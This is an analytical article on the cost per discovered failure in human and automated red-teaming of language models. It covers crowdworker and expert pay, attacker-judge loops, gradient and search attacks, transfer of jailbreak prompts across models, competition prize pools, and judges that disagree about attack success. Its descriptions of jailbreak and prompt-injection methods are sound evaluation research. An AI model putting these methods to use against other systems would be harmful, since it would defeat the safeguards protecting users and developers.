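# Cost per discovered failure in automated and human red-teaming of language models

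## Red-teaming by people and by attacker models

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it, with the consent of its developer or an evaluator, to find out how it fails. The attackers can be people, who work for wages, fees or prizes, or other language models, whose computation costs money. A natural way to compare the cost of the two methods is to divide the total spent on each by the number of failures it found.

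The term "red-teaming" comes from the military. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to American Cold War simulations of the 1960s that tried to anticipate Soviet threats. Computer security specialists later used the term for authorised break-ins to networks. In AI, it has mostly come to mean something narrower, testing a model by sending it prompts and examining its responses. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2024) reported that people at the hacker conference DEF CON used "AI red-teaming" as shorthand for this kind of testing.

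### The vocabulary, with a ginger cake

In an invented example, a bakery offers its customers a recipe assistant that the developer has trained to refuse to name the secret ingredient in the ginger cake. The assistant is the *target*, the model under attack. "Get the assistant to name the ingredient" is a *scenario*, a fixed setting with a stated goal that a tester can pursue as many times as the budget allows. Each attack sent to the target is an *attempt*. The *judge* is the person or program that decides whether the reply reveals the secret. Here, a few lines of code that search for the ingredient's name would almost be enough, though they would miss a reply that spells it backwards. Most real harms are harder to recognise. At the DEF CON event that CSET described, human judges worked all weekend to read every report.

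A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse, such as a customer's message that gets the ingredient out of the assistant. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider hides an instruction in something the assistant reads, such as a recipe page, and the assistant follows it while helping an unsuspecting customer. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intentions the attack defeats. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, while in a prompt injection a third party works against the user, for instance by making the system leak private data or send e-mails the user never asked for.

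The *attack success rate* is the share of attacks that make the target fail, and it can vary greatly depending on whether it is calculated per attempt or per scenario. If the bakery has ten secrets, each with its own scenario, a tester who makes 50 attempts at each will make 500 in total. If 20 of those attempts succeed, spread across six scenarios, the rate is 4% by attempts and 60% by scenarios. A reader who saw these figures in two different papers could easily and wrongly conclude that one attacker was fifteen times better than the other.

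### People and their pay

Crowdworkers, who are paid per task for short online work, are the cheapest human attackers by the hour. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations with a model, and estimated that a worker could finish at least two sets an hour. They paid a smaller group from the freelance site Upwork $20 an hour.

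Contractors with a professional background cost several times as much. Mercor's *AI Safety Red Teamer*, an undated listing from a firm that supplies AI laboratories with human experts, offers $70 to $84 an hour and asks for a degree and at least five years' experience. Domain experts such as chemists and lawyers cost more still, and developers hire them for their knowledge of the harm rather than their skill with prompts. Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, reported for the *Financial Times* that OpenAI had hired 50 academics and other experts to test GPT-4 before its release. Each spent 10 to 40 hours on it, and most of those she interviewed earned about $100 an hour. If all 50 earned that rate, their fees would have totaled between $50,000 and $200,000. When OpenAI called for members for a standing network of testers in 2023, it said that some might contribute as little as five to ten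 hours a year. It offered to pay members for their time on projects, usually under a non-disclosure agreement.

In competitions and bounties, the organiser pays for results instead of hours. Nasr and colleagues, for example, ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. When a competition offers prizes, the prize budget leaves out the hours worked by entrants who win nothing. A bounty fixes the price of each failure in advance but not the number of failures, whereas a developer who pays wages knows only the cost of an hour in advance. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a "universal" jailbreak, one that can defeat its predefined biosafety challenge, from $25,000 to $50,000, with smaller awards possible for partial wins.

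Developers also keep red-teamers on staff. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* lists a salary range of $158,400 to $320,000 plus equity. The duties include reviewing bounty submissions for severity and novelty before OpenAI pays out, so even a scheme that pays only for results also requires salaried labour.

### The automated loop

An attacker model does roughly what a person at a keyboard does, and the exercise runs in a loop:

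1. A person or a model writes down the goal, such as getting the bakery's assistant to name the ingredient.
2. The attacker model takes the goal and writes an attack.
3. The target responds. If it is an agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as e-mail or a browser, it may also act.
4. The judge, usually another model or a classifier, scores the response.
5. The attacker model receives the response and the score, revises the attack, and the loop returns to the third step until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

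Each pass therefore uses computation for up to three components: the attacker, the target and the judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) says that models now routinely write and judge the attacks, but that manual work is still critical for finding new kinds of attack. CSET pointed out that software for automating these tests cannot determine which failures its users should test for.

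Attacker models differ in how they get better at attacking, which affects where the money goes. The simplest kind, a *prompted attacker*, is an ordinary model given a written instruction. It needs no training, so its costs are computation and the time someone spends on the instruction. That time can be short. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) typically needed a few minutes of trial and error to find a prompt for testing a new behaviour.

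*Search methods* generate many candidate attacks, score them, keep the best and alter those again. Nasr and colleagues used a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggested the alterations. Other searches use gradients, calculating from the target's internal values which changes to the text would push the output towards the goal. This requires access to the inside of the model. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, a well-known gradient method, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to tune a string of only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). They still call current gradient attacks unreliable. Strictly, each query is an attempt, so a search can succeed in every scenario and still have a very low success rate per attempt.

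*Reinforcement learning* trains the attacker model to produce more of the attacks that earn a high reward. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a reward that combines the verdict of moderation models, a rule tied to the specific goal, and a bonus for differing from past attacks. The bonus is included because automated attackers otherwise tend to repeat themselves. Much of the spending goes to training, before the first useful attack. How much this adds to the cost per failure depends on how many failures the trained attacker finds and how many targets it is used against.

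### Two studies from 2022

The comparison between people and attacker models goes back to two papers from 2022, one for each method. Perez and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, published the first. They used Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to attack a chatbot built on the same model. Gopher wrote 500,000 questions that might open a conversation. A smaller model trained to recognise offensive language flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies, or 3.7%. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning pushed the rate above 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

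The researchers then searched the same 500,000 replies for runs of 13 consecutive words that also occurred in the training data, and found 1,709 replies that leaked such text. The questions and answers already existed, so this second batch of failures required only a new check. There is no obviously right way to split the cost of generating the replies between the two batches.

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, with four versions of each size. At every turn the interface showed the worker two replies and asked for the more harmful one, which gave the worker two chances to catch a failure. After each conversation the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. By these ratings about 35% of attacks succeeded, which would be about 13,600.

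That number is uncertain. Reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 transcripts, and their agreement with each other and with the original worker was low, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32 (1 is perfect agreement). It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or no success. Some workers had also found a template in which they could swap a word or two and submit the result as a new attack, a practice that piece rates encourage. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. The models' training data included Python code, but the researchers saw no attacks related to writing code.

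The 35% and 3.7% figures come from different setups, so they don't show that people were ten times better. The crowdworkers were trying to make the model misbehave and could adapt over several turns. The attacker model behind the 3.7% had only a bland prompt for questions to ask someone, and each question stood alone. The targets and judges also differed. Ganguli and colleagues called manual red-teaming by crowdworkers expensive and possibly slow at scale, and left a direct comparison of the two methods to future work.

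### The cost fraction

The basic quantity is total spending divided by the number of distinct failures. A *distinct failure* is one that has survived checking and is not a variant of a failure already on the list. Write *C* for total spending and *D* for distinct failures. The average cost then breaks down like this:

$$\text{average cost} = \frac{C}{D} = \frac{c}{p \times q \times u}$$

Here *c* is total spending per attempt, *p* is the attack success rate per attempt, *q* is the share of apparent failures that checking confirms, and *u* is the share of confirmed failures that are distinct.

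In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, a conversation cost $1.50 to $1.90 in pay at the Mechanical Turk rate, and about 35% of conversations counted as successes by the workers' own ratings. That works out to $4.30 to $5.40 in pay per claimed success. If, purely as an illustration, half of the claimed successes were confirmed on checking and one in ten of those was distinct, the pay per confirmed, distinct success would be twenty times higher, about $86 to $109. This would still exclude the researchers' salaries and all other costs besides the workers' pay.

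To compare the two methods, one divides the average cost for people by the average cost for the attacker model:

$$R = \frac{C_{\text{people}} / D_{\text{people}}}{C_{\text{model}} / D_{\text{model}}}$$

In the imaginary bakery example, suppose people find three distinct failures for $600 and an attacker model finds two for $100. The average costs per failure are $200 and $50, so *R* is 4, meaning people cost four times as much per failure. *R* doesn't show whether the attacker model's two failures are among the three that people found. If either method finds nothing, the ratio has no meaningful value, even if the money bought useful reassurance.

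OpenAI distinguishes an issue (such as hate speech), an example of the issue, and an attack that produces the example. One issue can have many examples, and each example many attacks, so the same exercise can yield a handful of failures or thousands, depending on which is counted. OpenAI credits people with finding a diversity of all three, and automation with producing examples and attacks at larger scale. Counting attacks will therefore tend to favor the attacker model.

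### Who uses the ratio

Cost per discovered failure can help a manager decide how much to spend on human and automated red-teaming. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) makes the usual complaint that manual work takes skilled people, long planning and a lot of time, and it recommends automation under human oversight. Some cost figures come from the neighbouring field of penetration testing, in which testers attack a computer network with its owner's permission. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) puts the running cost of one agent at $18.21 an hour, or $37,876 for a year of 40-hour weeks, against a salary of $125,034 for a human tester. These figures are for working time, so they settle the staffing question only if the agent finds as much in an hour as the person does.

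Tools are easier to compare fairly, because buyers can run every candidate on the same target and count findings the same way. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) does this on a practice network with deliberate weaknesses. Anthropic's model Opus 4.8 cost $3.63 per confirmed finding inside a harness, which is software that organises the model's work, and $8.26 without one. The paper also estimates that a junior tester at $150 an hour would need 8 to 16 hours to cover the network, at 10 to 21 times the cost of the harness. It rightly calls this comparison illustrative, because the tester's hours are an estimate and come with no count of findings.

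Developers who want training data need attacks in bulk. Ganguli and colleagues collected 17,739 of their attacks, nearly half the total, against a single model so that they could train another model to score harmlessness. Human exercises cannot supply the volume and diversity of attacks that training needs, according to OpenAI's post *GPT‑Red* (2026), which describes an attacker model built partly to generate attacks for training. The fortieth variant of a known attack may still be useful for training, though it is no use to a tester who wants to know in how many ways a system can fail.

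## What goes into the cost on each side

Any figure for cost per discovered failure depends on which expenses count toward total spending, *C* in the formula above. The easiest numbers to find leave out a lot of the cost. They are wages or prize totals for human red-teamers and, for attacker models, the API bill, which is what the provider charges for sending text to a model and getting text back.

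| Item | People | Attacker model |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Recruiting, vetting and briefing testers | Engineering, plus training if the attacker needs it |
| Writing attacks | Wages, fees or prizes | Computation for the attacker |
| Target usage | Computation for the replies | The same, usually for many more replies |
| First verdict | Testers' own ratings, or human judges | Computation for the judge |
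| Triage | Staff who reproduce and sort the reports | The same, usually for many more reports |
| Platform | Interface, test environment, monitoring | Attack software, test environment, monitoring |
| Care | Support for testers exposed to disturbing material | Support for the staff who check the results |

Costs common to both methods don't cancel out of the ratio *R*. In the bakery example, people found three failures for $600 and the attacker model found two for $100, so *R* is 4. Suppose each exercise also needed its own $500 copy of the recipe assistant that could be attacked safely. The average cost per failure becomes $367 for people and $300 for the model, and *R* falls to about 1.2, even though neither found more or fewer failures.

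### An itemised bill for an automated attacker

*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) breaks down the computing costs of an automated exercise. Its system, AutoRISE, improves the program that writes the attacks instead of improving one attack at a time. A coding agent (Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6) edits the program, and a fixed harness runs it for five minutes. Three judge models from different companies then vote on every reply. If the score rises, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it reverts to the previous version and tries another edit.

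The researchers ran 36 of these cycles against four models that are fairly easy to jailbreak, and 150 against two harder ones, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. The two runs together cost $115.85.

| | Easier targets | Harder targets |
|---|---|---|
| Writing attacks | $0.70 | $2.57 |
| Target replies | $18.30 | $17.90 |
| Judging | $22.01 | $54.04 |
| Measuring how similar attacks are | $0.06 | $0.28 |
| **Total** | **$41.07** | **$74.78** |
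| Attempts | 1,341 | 5,097 |
| Jailbreaks, by majority vote | 579 | 258 |
| Cost per jailbreak | $0.07 | $0.29 |

Judging took 54% of the money in the first run and 72% in the second, because three models read every prompt and reply in full. Writing the attacks, which is the work a human red-teamer gets paid for, took less than 4% in both. An attempt cost 1.5 cents on the harder targets and 3.1 cents on the easier ones, because refusals are shorter than compliant answers. But only 5% of attempts on the harder targets succeeded, compared with 43% on the easier ones, so each jailbreak of a harder target cost four times as much.

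Human red-teaming also involves paying for the target model's replies. At AutoRISE's prices, a reply from the easier targets cost a little over a cent, which is small compared with the $1.50 or more that Ganguli and colleagues paid a crowdworker per conversation.

Gautam and colleagues estimated the $115.85 by inferring the number of tokens from the length of the text and multiplying by list prices, using GPT-4o's prices for two models that had no public price. The estimate excludes the coding agent, which read results and rewrote code over 186 cycles. If that cost $0.50 a cycle (an invented figure), it would add $93 and nearly double the total. The estimate also excludes the researchers' salaries and the separate experiments they ran to test the method. The system needs no human annotation in operation, but the researchers tested its judges on 1,100 replies that people had labelled for earlier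 datasets, and the total leaves out the cost of that labelling.

The largest omission is probably human checking. For example, if a reviewer paid $20 an hour spent three minutes on each of the 579 jailbreaks from the first run, checking would cost $579 in total, or $1 per jailbreak, compared with seven cents to find each one. Developers don't have to check every jailbreak. They might check only a sample if they want training data, but they would want a person to read anything serious before deciding whether to delay a release.

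### Why failed runs count

Failed attempts can cost much more than successful ones. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 70 security puzzles, each hiding a "flag", a string of characters that proves the attacker got in. Only 28 of the puzzles are some form of prompt injection. The others involve tasks such as fooling an image classifier or finding a pattern in a dataset, so the benchmark is broader than red-teaming a language model. Most models attempted each puzzle ten times. The harness did not let a model give up, so a run continued until the model submitted the right flag or reached 100 steps.

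The average cost per model ranges from $0.002 to $6.06 for successful runs and from $0.096 to $133.35 for failed runs. These ranges mostly reflect how expensive the different models are. Within any one model, failed runs still cost much more than successful ones, because a run stops when it finds the flag but otherwise keeps using tokens until it hits the limit.

It is tempting to quote the price of the successful runs, since those are the ones that produced something. But nobody knows beforehand which runs will succeed, so a buyer has to pay for the failures as well. If a share *p* of runs succeed, each success comes with (1 − *p*)/*p* failures on average. With *s* as the average cost of a successful run and *f* as the average cost of a failed one:

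$$\text{cost per success} = s + \frac{1-p}{p} \times f$$

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 328 runs and failed in 372. Its successful runs cost $0.77 on average and its failed runs $11.92. Including the failures, each success cost $14.29 (0.77 + (372/328) × 11.92), almost 19 times the average cost of a successful run alone.

| Model | Successful run | Failed run | Per success, with failures | Puzzles solved | Total spending per puzzle solved |
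|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.012 | $0.16 | $0.80 | 27 | $3.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $0.77 | $11.92 | $14.29 | 43 | $109 |
| GPT-4.5 | $6.06 | $133.35 | $234.24 | 34 | $930 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | none | $0.82 | none | 0 | none |

Llama 3.3 70B is the clearest example of why the cost of failed runs should be included. Its 700 runs cost $575.76 and solved nothing, so counting only successful runs would put its cost at zero.

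The last column divides each model's total bill by the number of different puzzles it solved. This measure is stricter than the cost per success because solving the same puzzle ten times counts once. It also overstates what a real exercise would cost, since a tester would normally stop after the first solution, whereas Dawson and colleagues repeated the runs to measure reliability. The models and prices are also old, so the gap between the columns matters more than the dollar amounts.

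Gemini 2.0 Flash cost about a thirtieth as much per puzzle as Claude, but Claude solved every puzzle that Gemini solved and 16 more. Gemini solved none of those 16 in ten runs, so its lower price would not have helped a buyer who needed one of them solved.

The cost of a failed run depends partly on when it is stopped. Claude's successful runs averaged 26 messages and its unsuccessful ones 110, so a lower limit on run length would have saved a good deal of money. It would also have cut off some late successes. On one puzzle that only Claude solved, its winning runs used more than four times as many tokens as its average success. Dawson and colleagues suggest that models would benefit from judging better when to abandon a line of attack.

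The same accounting applies to human testers. An expert paid $100 an hour who works for 40 hours and finds nothing adds $4,000 to the total cost of the failures the other testers found.

### Three hours against Llama Scout

Some papers report time saved instead of money. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe an agent built at Dreadnode, the security firm that also produced AIRTBench. The operator types a goal in ordinary language, and the agent picks from more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways of transforming a prompt, such as encoding or translating it. It then runs the attacks, scores the replies and writes a report. Dheekonda et al. claim this cuts weeks of work to hours.

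In the case study, one operator used the agent against Meta's Llama Scout. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports 68 harmful goals and 674 attacks in roughly three hours, with an attack success rate of 85%. A single "attack" can include many attempts, since one of the methods, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, is a search that sends the target one variation after another. The attack count therefore doesn't show how much computation the exercise used, and neither the paper's headline results nor the article states what the exercise cost.

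The team acknowledges that the three hours cover a narrow slice of what the system can do, and that a comprehensive assessment would take closer to days. They haven't formally compared the agent with expert humans, so the contrast between weeks and hours does not come from a matched test. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, at social engineering that depends on context, and on systems with little history of attacks. He also said the model running the agent sometimes refuses to assemble an attack because it interprets the operator's goal as harmful. The team therefore used a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI as both attacker and judge. According to the article, Llama Scout is a mid-sized open model from April 2025, so an 85% success rate against it is weak evidence about current frontier systems.

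Dheekonda and colleagues stress that the case study used no human-written code, but this is true only of the operator's three hours. People still had to build the attack library and the software around it, and that work is an engineering cost even if a customer pays for it through a subscription.

Someone then has to review the results. If the 85% applies to the 674 attacks, there were about 570 apparent successes, and reviewing them at three minutes each would take more than 28 hours. Help Net Security also says that the skilled work moves from setting up attacks to deciding which of several hundred findings matter. Reviewers also need support, because checking the output exposes them to harmful material even when the attacks are automated. The published findings include instructions for self-harm and a manual for stalking.

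### Wages, and hours nobody measured

Pay for human red-teamers is fairly well documented, ranging from around $15 an hour for crowdworkers to about $100 for outside experts. Hourly costs for staff are harder to estimate, but the salary range OpenAI advertised for a biosafety red-teamer works out to about $76 to $154 an hour over a 2,080-hour year, before equity and overheads. Such staff also review bounty submissions, so an hour of review can cost more than an hour of attacking the model.

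Labor cost is the hourly rate multiplied by the hours worked, and evidence on the hours is limited. OpenAI's outside experts each spent between 10 and 40 hours on GPT-4, which is a fourfold difference in cost at the same rate. Other comparisons assume the number of hours.

A well-known example comes from software hacking rather than red-teaming of a language model. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the public descriptions of 15 known flaws in ordinary programs, such as WordPress plugins, and asked it to exploit them. A run cost $3.52 on average, and 40% of runs succeeded. The cost per successful exploit should include the failed runs, which brings it to $8.80.

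The human cost in that paper is $25 per flaw, 2.8 times the agent's. No human took part, and Fang and colleagues assumed that an expert would need 30 minutes per flaw at $50 an hour. They say that this labour cost is an estimate meant to show a trend. The result depends on the assumed time. If the expert needed ten minutes, the human would cost $8.33, slightly less than the agent. At two hours, the human would cost $100, about eleven times as much as the agent.

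The $8.80 excludes the time the researchers spent checking by hand whether each exploit had worked. It also covers only exploiting a flaw that somebody else had already found. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws in up to five tries at each. If a run still cost $3.52 and the agent used all five tries on every flaw, that one success would have cost about $264. This figure is more relevant to the cost of discovering failures, and it is roughly ten times the assumed human cost, while $8.80 is about a third of it. The comparison is unfair to the agent, though, because an expert would presumably also need much more than 30 minutes to find a flaw without being told where it was.

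Measured human hours can also mislead. Dawson and colleagues report how long people on Dreadnode's puzzle site took to solve the AIRTBench puzzles, and conclude that models can be more than 5,000 times as efficient on hard ones. One puzzle classed as easy, which 82% of the people who tried it solved, took people 41.6 hours on average. Models needed about a minute. Another took people 2,440 hours, which would be more than a year of full-time work. These look like elapsed times that include nights, weekends and other time away from the puzzle. At $50 an hour, the easy puzzle would cost $2,080 per human solution, and I doubt that anyone would pay that. Wages pay for time spent working, so elapsed time is a poor basis for estimating labor costs.

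### Prize pools

The organiser of a competition knows exactly how much prize money is on offer, but that sum shouldn't be treated as the cost of the participants' labour. The problem of accounting for their hours therefore remains.

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) lists $37,500 in prizes for HackAPrompt, an early prompt-hacking contest. By the amounts given in the paper, $16,500 of that was cash, which went to the top five teams and one special award. Much of the rest was credit for the sponsors' services. More than 2,800 people took part and wrote over 600,000 prompts, so the full pool works out to about $13 per participant and six cents per prompt, though nearly all participants earned nothing.

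If the average participant spent five hours on the contest, which is a guess for illustration, participants worked 14,000 hours in total. At $20 an hour, that work would have cost $280,000, more than seven times the prize pool. The prize pool also excludes the work of the organisers, who designed ten challenges, built a testing site, re-ran the submissions to check that they were valid and held office hours for competitors.

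The cost per failure also depends on what counts as a failure. The formal submissions contained 34,641 successful prompts, which works out to about $1.08 in prizes per successful prompt. Contestants beat nine of the ten challenges, so counting each beaten challenge as one failure gives $4,167 per failure.

Whether to count unpaid hours depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company deciding whether to sponsor a contest needs to know what it will spend, and volunteers do lower that amount. A comparison of the effort people and machines need to find a failure has to include all the hours, paid or not. Mixing the two gives a meaningless result, because it compares a prize pool that leaves most of the labour unpaid with an API bill that covers every token.

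Free labour may also run short. In October 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that contestants attack AI agents by prompt injection, which takes considerably more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did in 2024, when the top contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne. According to Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, fewer people are now both able and willing to attempt these attacks. The company's online community has held at about 15,000 members, but he says it would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked to keep people engaged.

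That work and the platform both cost money. Gray Swan builds simulated environments for the agents, works with outside testers to attack those environments and see whether an agent could escape, and monitors the agents during the contest. It also offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and invites the best performers to join paid testing projects. Kahn gives no dollar figure for any of this. The $300,000 is therefore a lower bound on the cost of running the contest, and a poor measure of the value of the contestants' time.

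### Fixed costs and the break-even point

Training an attacker model, building a test environment and recruiting a team are *fixed costs*, which stay the same however many failures turn up. Computation, triage and wages for human attackers are *variable costs*, which mostly grow with the amount of testing. Human red-teaming usually has low fixed costs and high variable costs, while a trained attacker model has the reverse. The cheaper option therefore depends on how many failures the developer wants to find.

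Suppose that people cost *v*<sub>people</sub> for each distinct failure and have negligible fixed costs. The attacker model has a fixed cost *F* and then costs *v*<sub>model</sub> per failure. For *N* failures, the two bills are equal when

$$v_{\text{people}} \times N = F + v_{\text{model}} \times N$$

and solving for *N* gives the break-even number:

$$N^{*} = \frac{F}{v_{\text{people}} - v_{\text{model}}}$$

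If people have substantial fixed costs too, *F* is the difference between the two methods' fixed costs.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer spends $5 million training an automated attacker that then finds failures for $20 each, while people find them for $500 each. The attacker saves $480 per failure, so it breaks even at about 10,400 failures (5,000,000/480). Below that number, using people costs less in total, even though each additional failure they find costs 25 times as much.

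Small omissions in the variable cost can move the break-even point a long way. If triage raises the attacker's cost from $20 to $300 per failure and leaves the human figure unchanged, the break-even point rises to 25,000 failures. At $500 or more per failure, the attacker never breaks even. The formula also assumes, generously, that there are 10,400 distinct failures to find and that the last costs no more than the first.

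A prompted attacker costs much less to set up because it needs no training. Gautam and colleagues say that methods which train an attacker reportedly use hundreds to thousands of GPU-hours, and that AutoRISE is two orders of magnitude cheaper. That saving seems to be at the upper end of the range. At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, a thousand hours would cost $3,000, about 26 times AutoRISE's API bill, and a hundredfold difference would require nearly 4,000 hours.

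A trained attacker can have other uses, so red-teaming may not account for all of its training cost. The main other use is hardening, where the developer trains the target on the attacks so that it learns to resist them. OpenAI built its attacker model GPT-Red partly for this purpose. A sensible approach is to assign to red-teaming only the training cost that the developer would save by cancelling it. If the developer would train the attacker for hardening anyway, that saving is zero, and the attacker is cheaper than people from the first failure. If red-teaming is the only use, the whole $5 million counts.

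If neither use alone would justify training the attacker, there is no correct way to split the training cost between them. Charging half to each would halve the break-even number to about 5,200, but a quarter or three quarters would be just as defensible. It is better to publish the break-even number both with the full training cost and with none of it, so readers can see how much the choice matters.

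Reusing an attacker on several targets also spreads the fixed cost, provided that its attacks still work. Gautam and colleagues saved 200 prompts from each of their two runs and tried them on other models, at $1 to $3 per model. On Grok 4, which the system had never attacked, 44.5% of the prompts from the harder run succeeded, giving 89 jailbreaks at one to three cents each. On GPT-5.2, 8.5% succeeded, giving 17 jailbreaks at still only 6 to 18 cents each. The prompts from the easier run succeeded only 3% of the time on the strong models GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. Testing the next generation of models with that set would have meant paying for most of the search again.

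## What counts as a failure

AutoRISE spent seven cents per jailbreak on its easier targets, counting a reply as a jailbreak if at least two of three judge models marked it as harmful. Confirming that such a reply is a failure takes several more steps, and each can change the number of failures and therefore the cost per failure.

### From a reply to a counted failure

Suppose a customer attacks the bakery's recipe assistant, and it replies that the secret ingredient is a warming spice with a long history. Whether this is a failure depends on the *harm criterion*, the rule for what the target must not do. The reply is fine if the assistant must only avoid naming the ingredient, but it is a failure if the assistant must not help anyone guess it. The judge often applies the criterion by giving a score, in which case someone must also choose a *cutoff*, the lowest score that counts as a failure.

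A reviewer then checks that the attack followed the rules. A customer who types "ginger, cloves and cardamom" and gets the assistant to repeat it hasn't extracted a secret. Rules can also limit what the attacker may change. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation, which keeps the harmful request the same but changes the settings that control how randomly the target picks its words. Anyone running an open model can change those settings, but a bakery customer can't, so the same harmful reply could count as a failure in one exercise and not in another.

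The last step is to run the attack again, because the same attack can work once and then fail. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) generated 384 attacks and sent each one to the target 50 times. Many almost never succeeded, while others succeeded far more often, so a single try would sometimes put an attack in the wrong group. GPT-4o was the attacker, target and judge in this experiment, so the exact spread of success rates may not carry over to other systems.

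The number of failures counted depends heavily on the rule for repeated attempts. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts the usual rule, which requires one success in several attempts, with a strict rule that requires every attempt to succeed. Over five attempts, an attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of passing the usual rule and a 3% chance of passing the strict one. The strict rule measures reliability, but it would discard many failures that an attacker could exploit by retrying. Ten repeats at AutoRISE's prices would also cost 15 cents on the harder targets and 31 cents on the easier ones, where finding the jailbreak cost only seven cents.

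### Eight evaluators and the same replies

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming language models to see where their harm criteria came from. Five papers developed their own definition and 23 gave none. Another 23 took a definition from earlier work, and 18 left it to the judge model (some papers did both). Researchers who reuse a dataset or classifier often adopt its criterion without stating it.

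To see how much this matters, Wan and colleagues had eight evaluators from those papers judge the same replies. They put 520 harmful requests to small versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, using two attacks. One was a reduced version of GCG, the gradient search described earlier. The first author labelled all 1,040 replies to this attack by hand and found 48 successes, a success rate of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3.

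The table compares the evaluators with those labels. "Real" means that the human label agreed that the attack had succeeded.

| Evaluator | Flagged | Real | Share real | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 68 | 41 | 60% | 7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 45 | 69% | 3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 27 | 82% | 21 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 13 | 22% | 35 |
| GPT-4o, score, no stated criteria | 48 | 32 | 67% | 16 |
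| GPT-4o, yes or no, no stated criteria | 50 | 38 | 76% | 10 |
| GPT-4o, score, stated criteria | 65 | 41 | 63% | 7 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, stated criteria | 47 | 39 | 83% | 9 |

All eight evaluators rejected 918 of the replies and accepted 10. They disagreed about the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 real successes. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model.

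GPT-4o scoring without stated criteria flagged 48 replies, the same number as the human, so its overall success rate was right. But a third of its flags were wrong, and it missed an equal number of real successes. This judge scored replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 3 or higher as a success. Counting only a 5, as some papers do, cut its success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%, which would more than triple the cost per failure for the same replies. The other scoring judge used a scale of 0 to 10, and its success rate barely changed with the threshold because its scores clustered at the two ends.

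The choice of evaluator changed which model looked safer. Under the human labels, and for six of the eight evaluators, Llama 2 and Llama 3 were within about a percentage point of each other. OpenAI Moderation rated Llama 3 more than twice as vulnerable, at 7.7% against 3.5% for Llama 2. OpenAI Moderation scores the reply without the request, and it flagged many refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier gave the opposite ranking, with 1.9% for Llama 3 and 4.4% for Llama 2, mostly because it missed fake news and fake reviews that Llama 3 had written. After correction for multiple tests, the OpenAI gap was statistically significant but the HarmBench gap was not.

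Some of these disagreements are plain errors, while others come from different ideas of harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged it for violence and two treated it as parody. The story fulfils the request but seems unlikely to hurt anyone. Wan and colleagues dealt with this by setting two standards. They counted a response about weapons or hacking as a failure if it gave steps towards the goal, even if those steps would not work, but they counted fake news only if it could cause harm.

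The study has several limitations. One person supplied the human labels, using a criterion written after a pilot round, and could not check every factual claim. The requests were all in English and came from one dataset, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. The four GPT-4o prompts also differed in ways the table does not list. The review covered only papers that call their work red-teaming and appeared in major academic venues, so it may have missed industry reports.

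Large differences also remained large under every evaluator. The second attack, which alters the model's internal workings to suppress refusals, beat GCG by 58 to 91 percentage points. The choice of evaluator matters most when successes are rare or two rates are close, and both are likely when the target is well defended.

### Attacks that find the judge's mistakes

An automated search keeps the replies its judge scores highly, which can include harmless replies that the judge wrongly rates as harmful. *Best-of-N*, a simple attack of this kind, sends many slightly altered copies of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used up to 10,000 copies per request. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000 (an invented rate), 10,000 harmless replies would produce about ten false successes.

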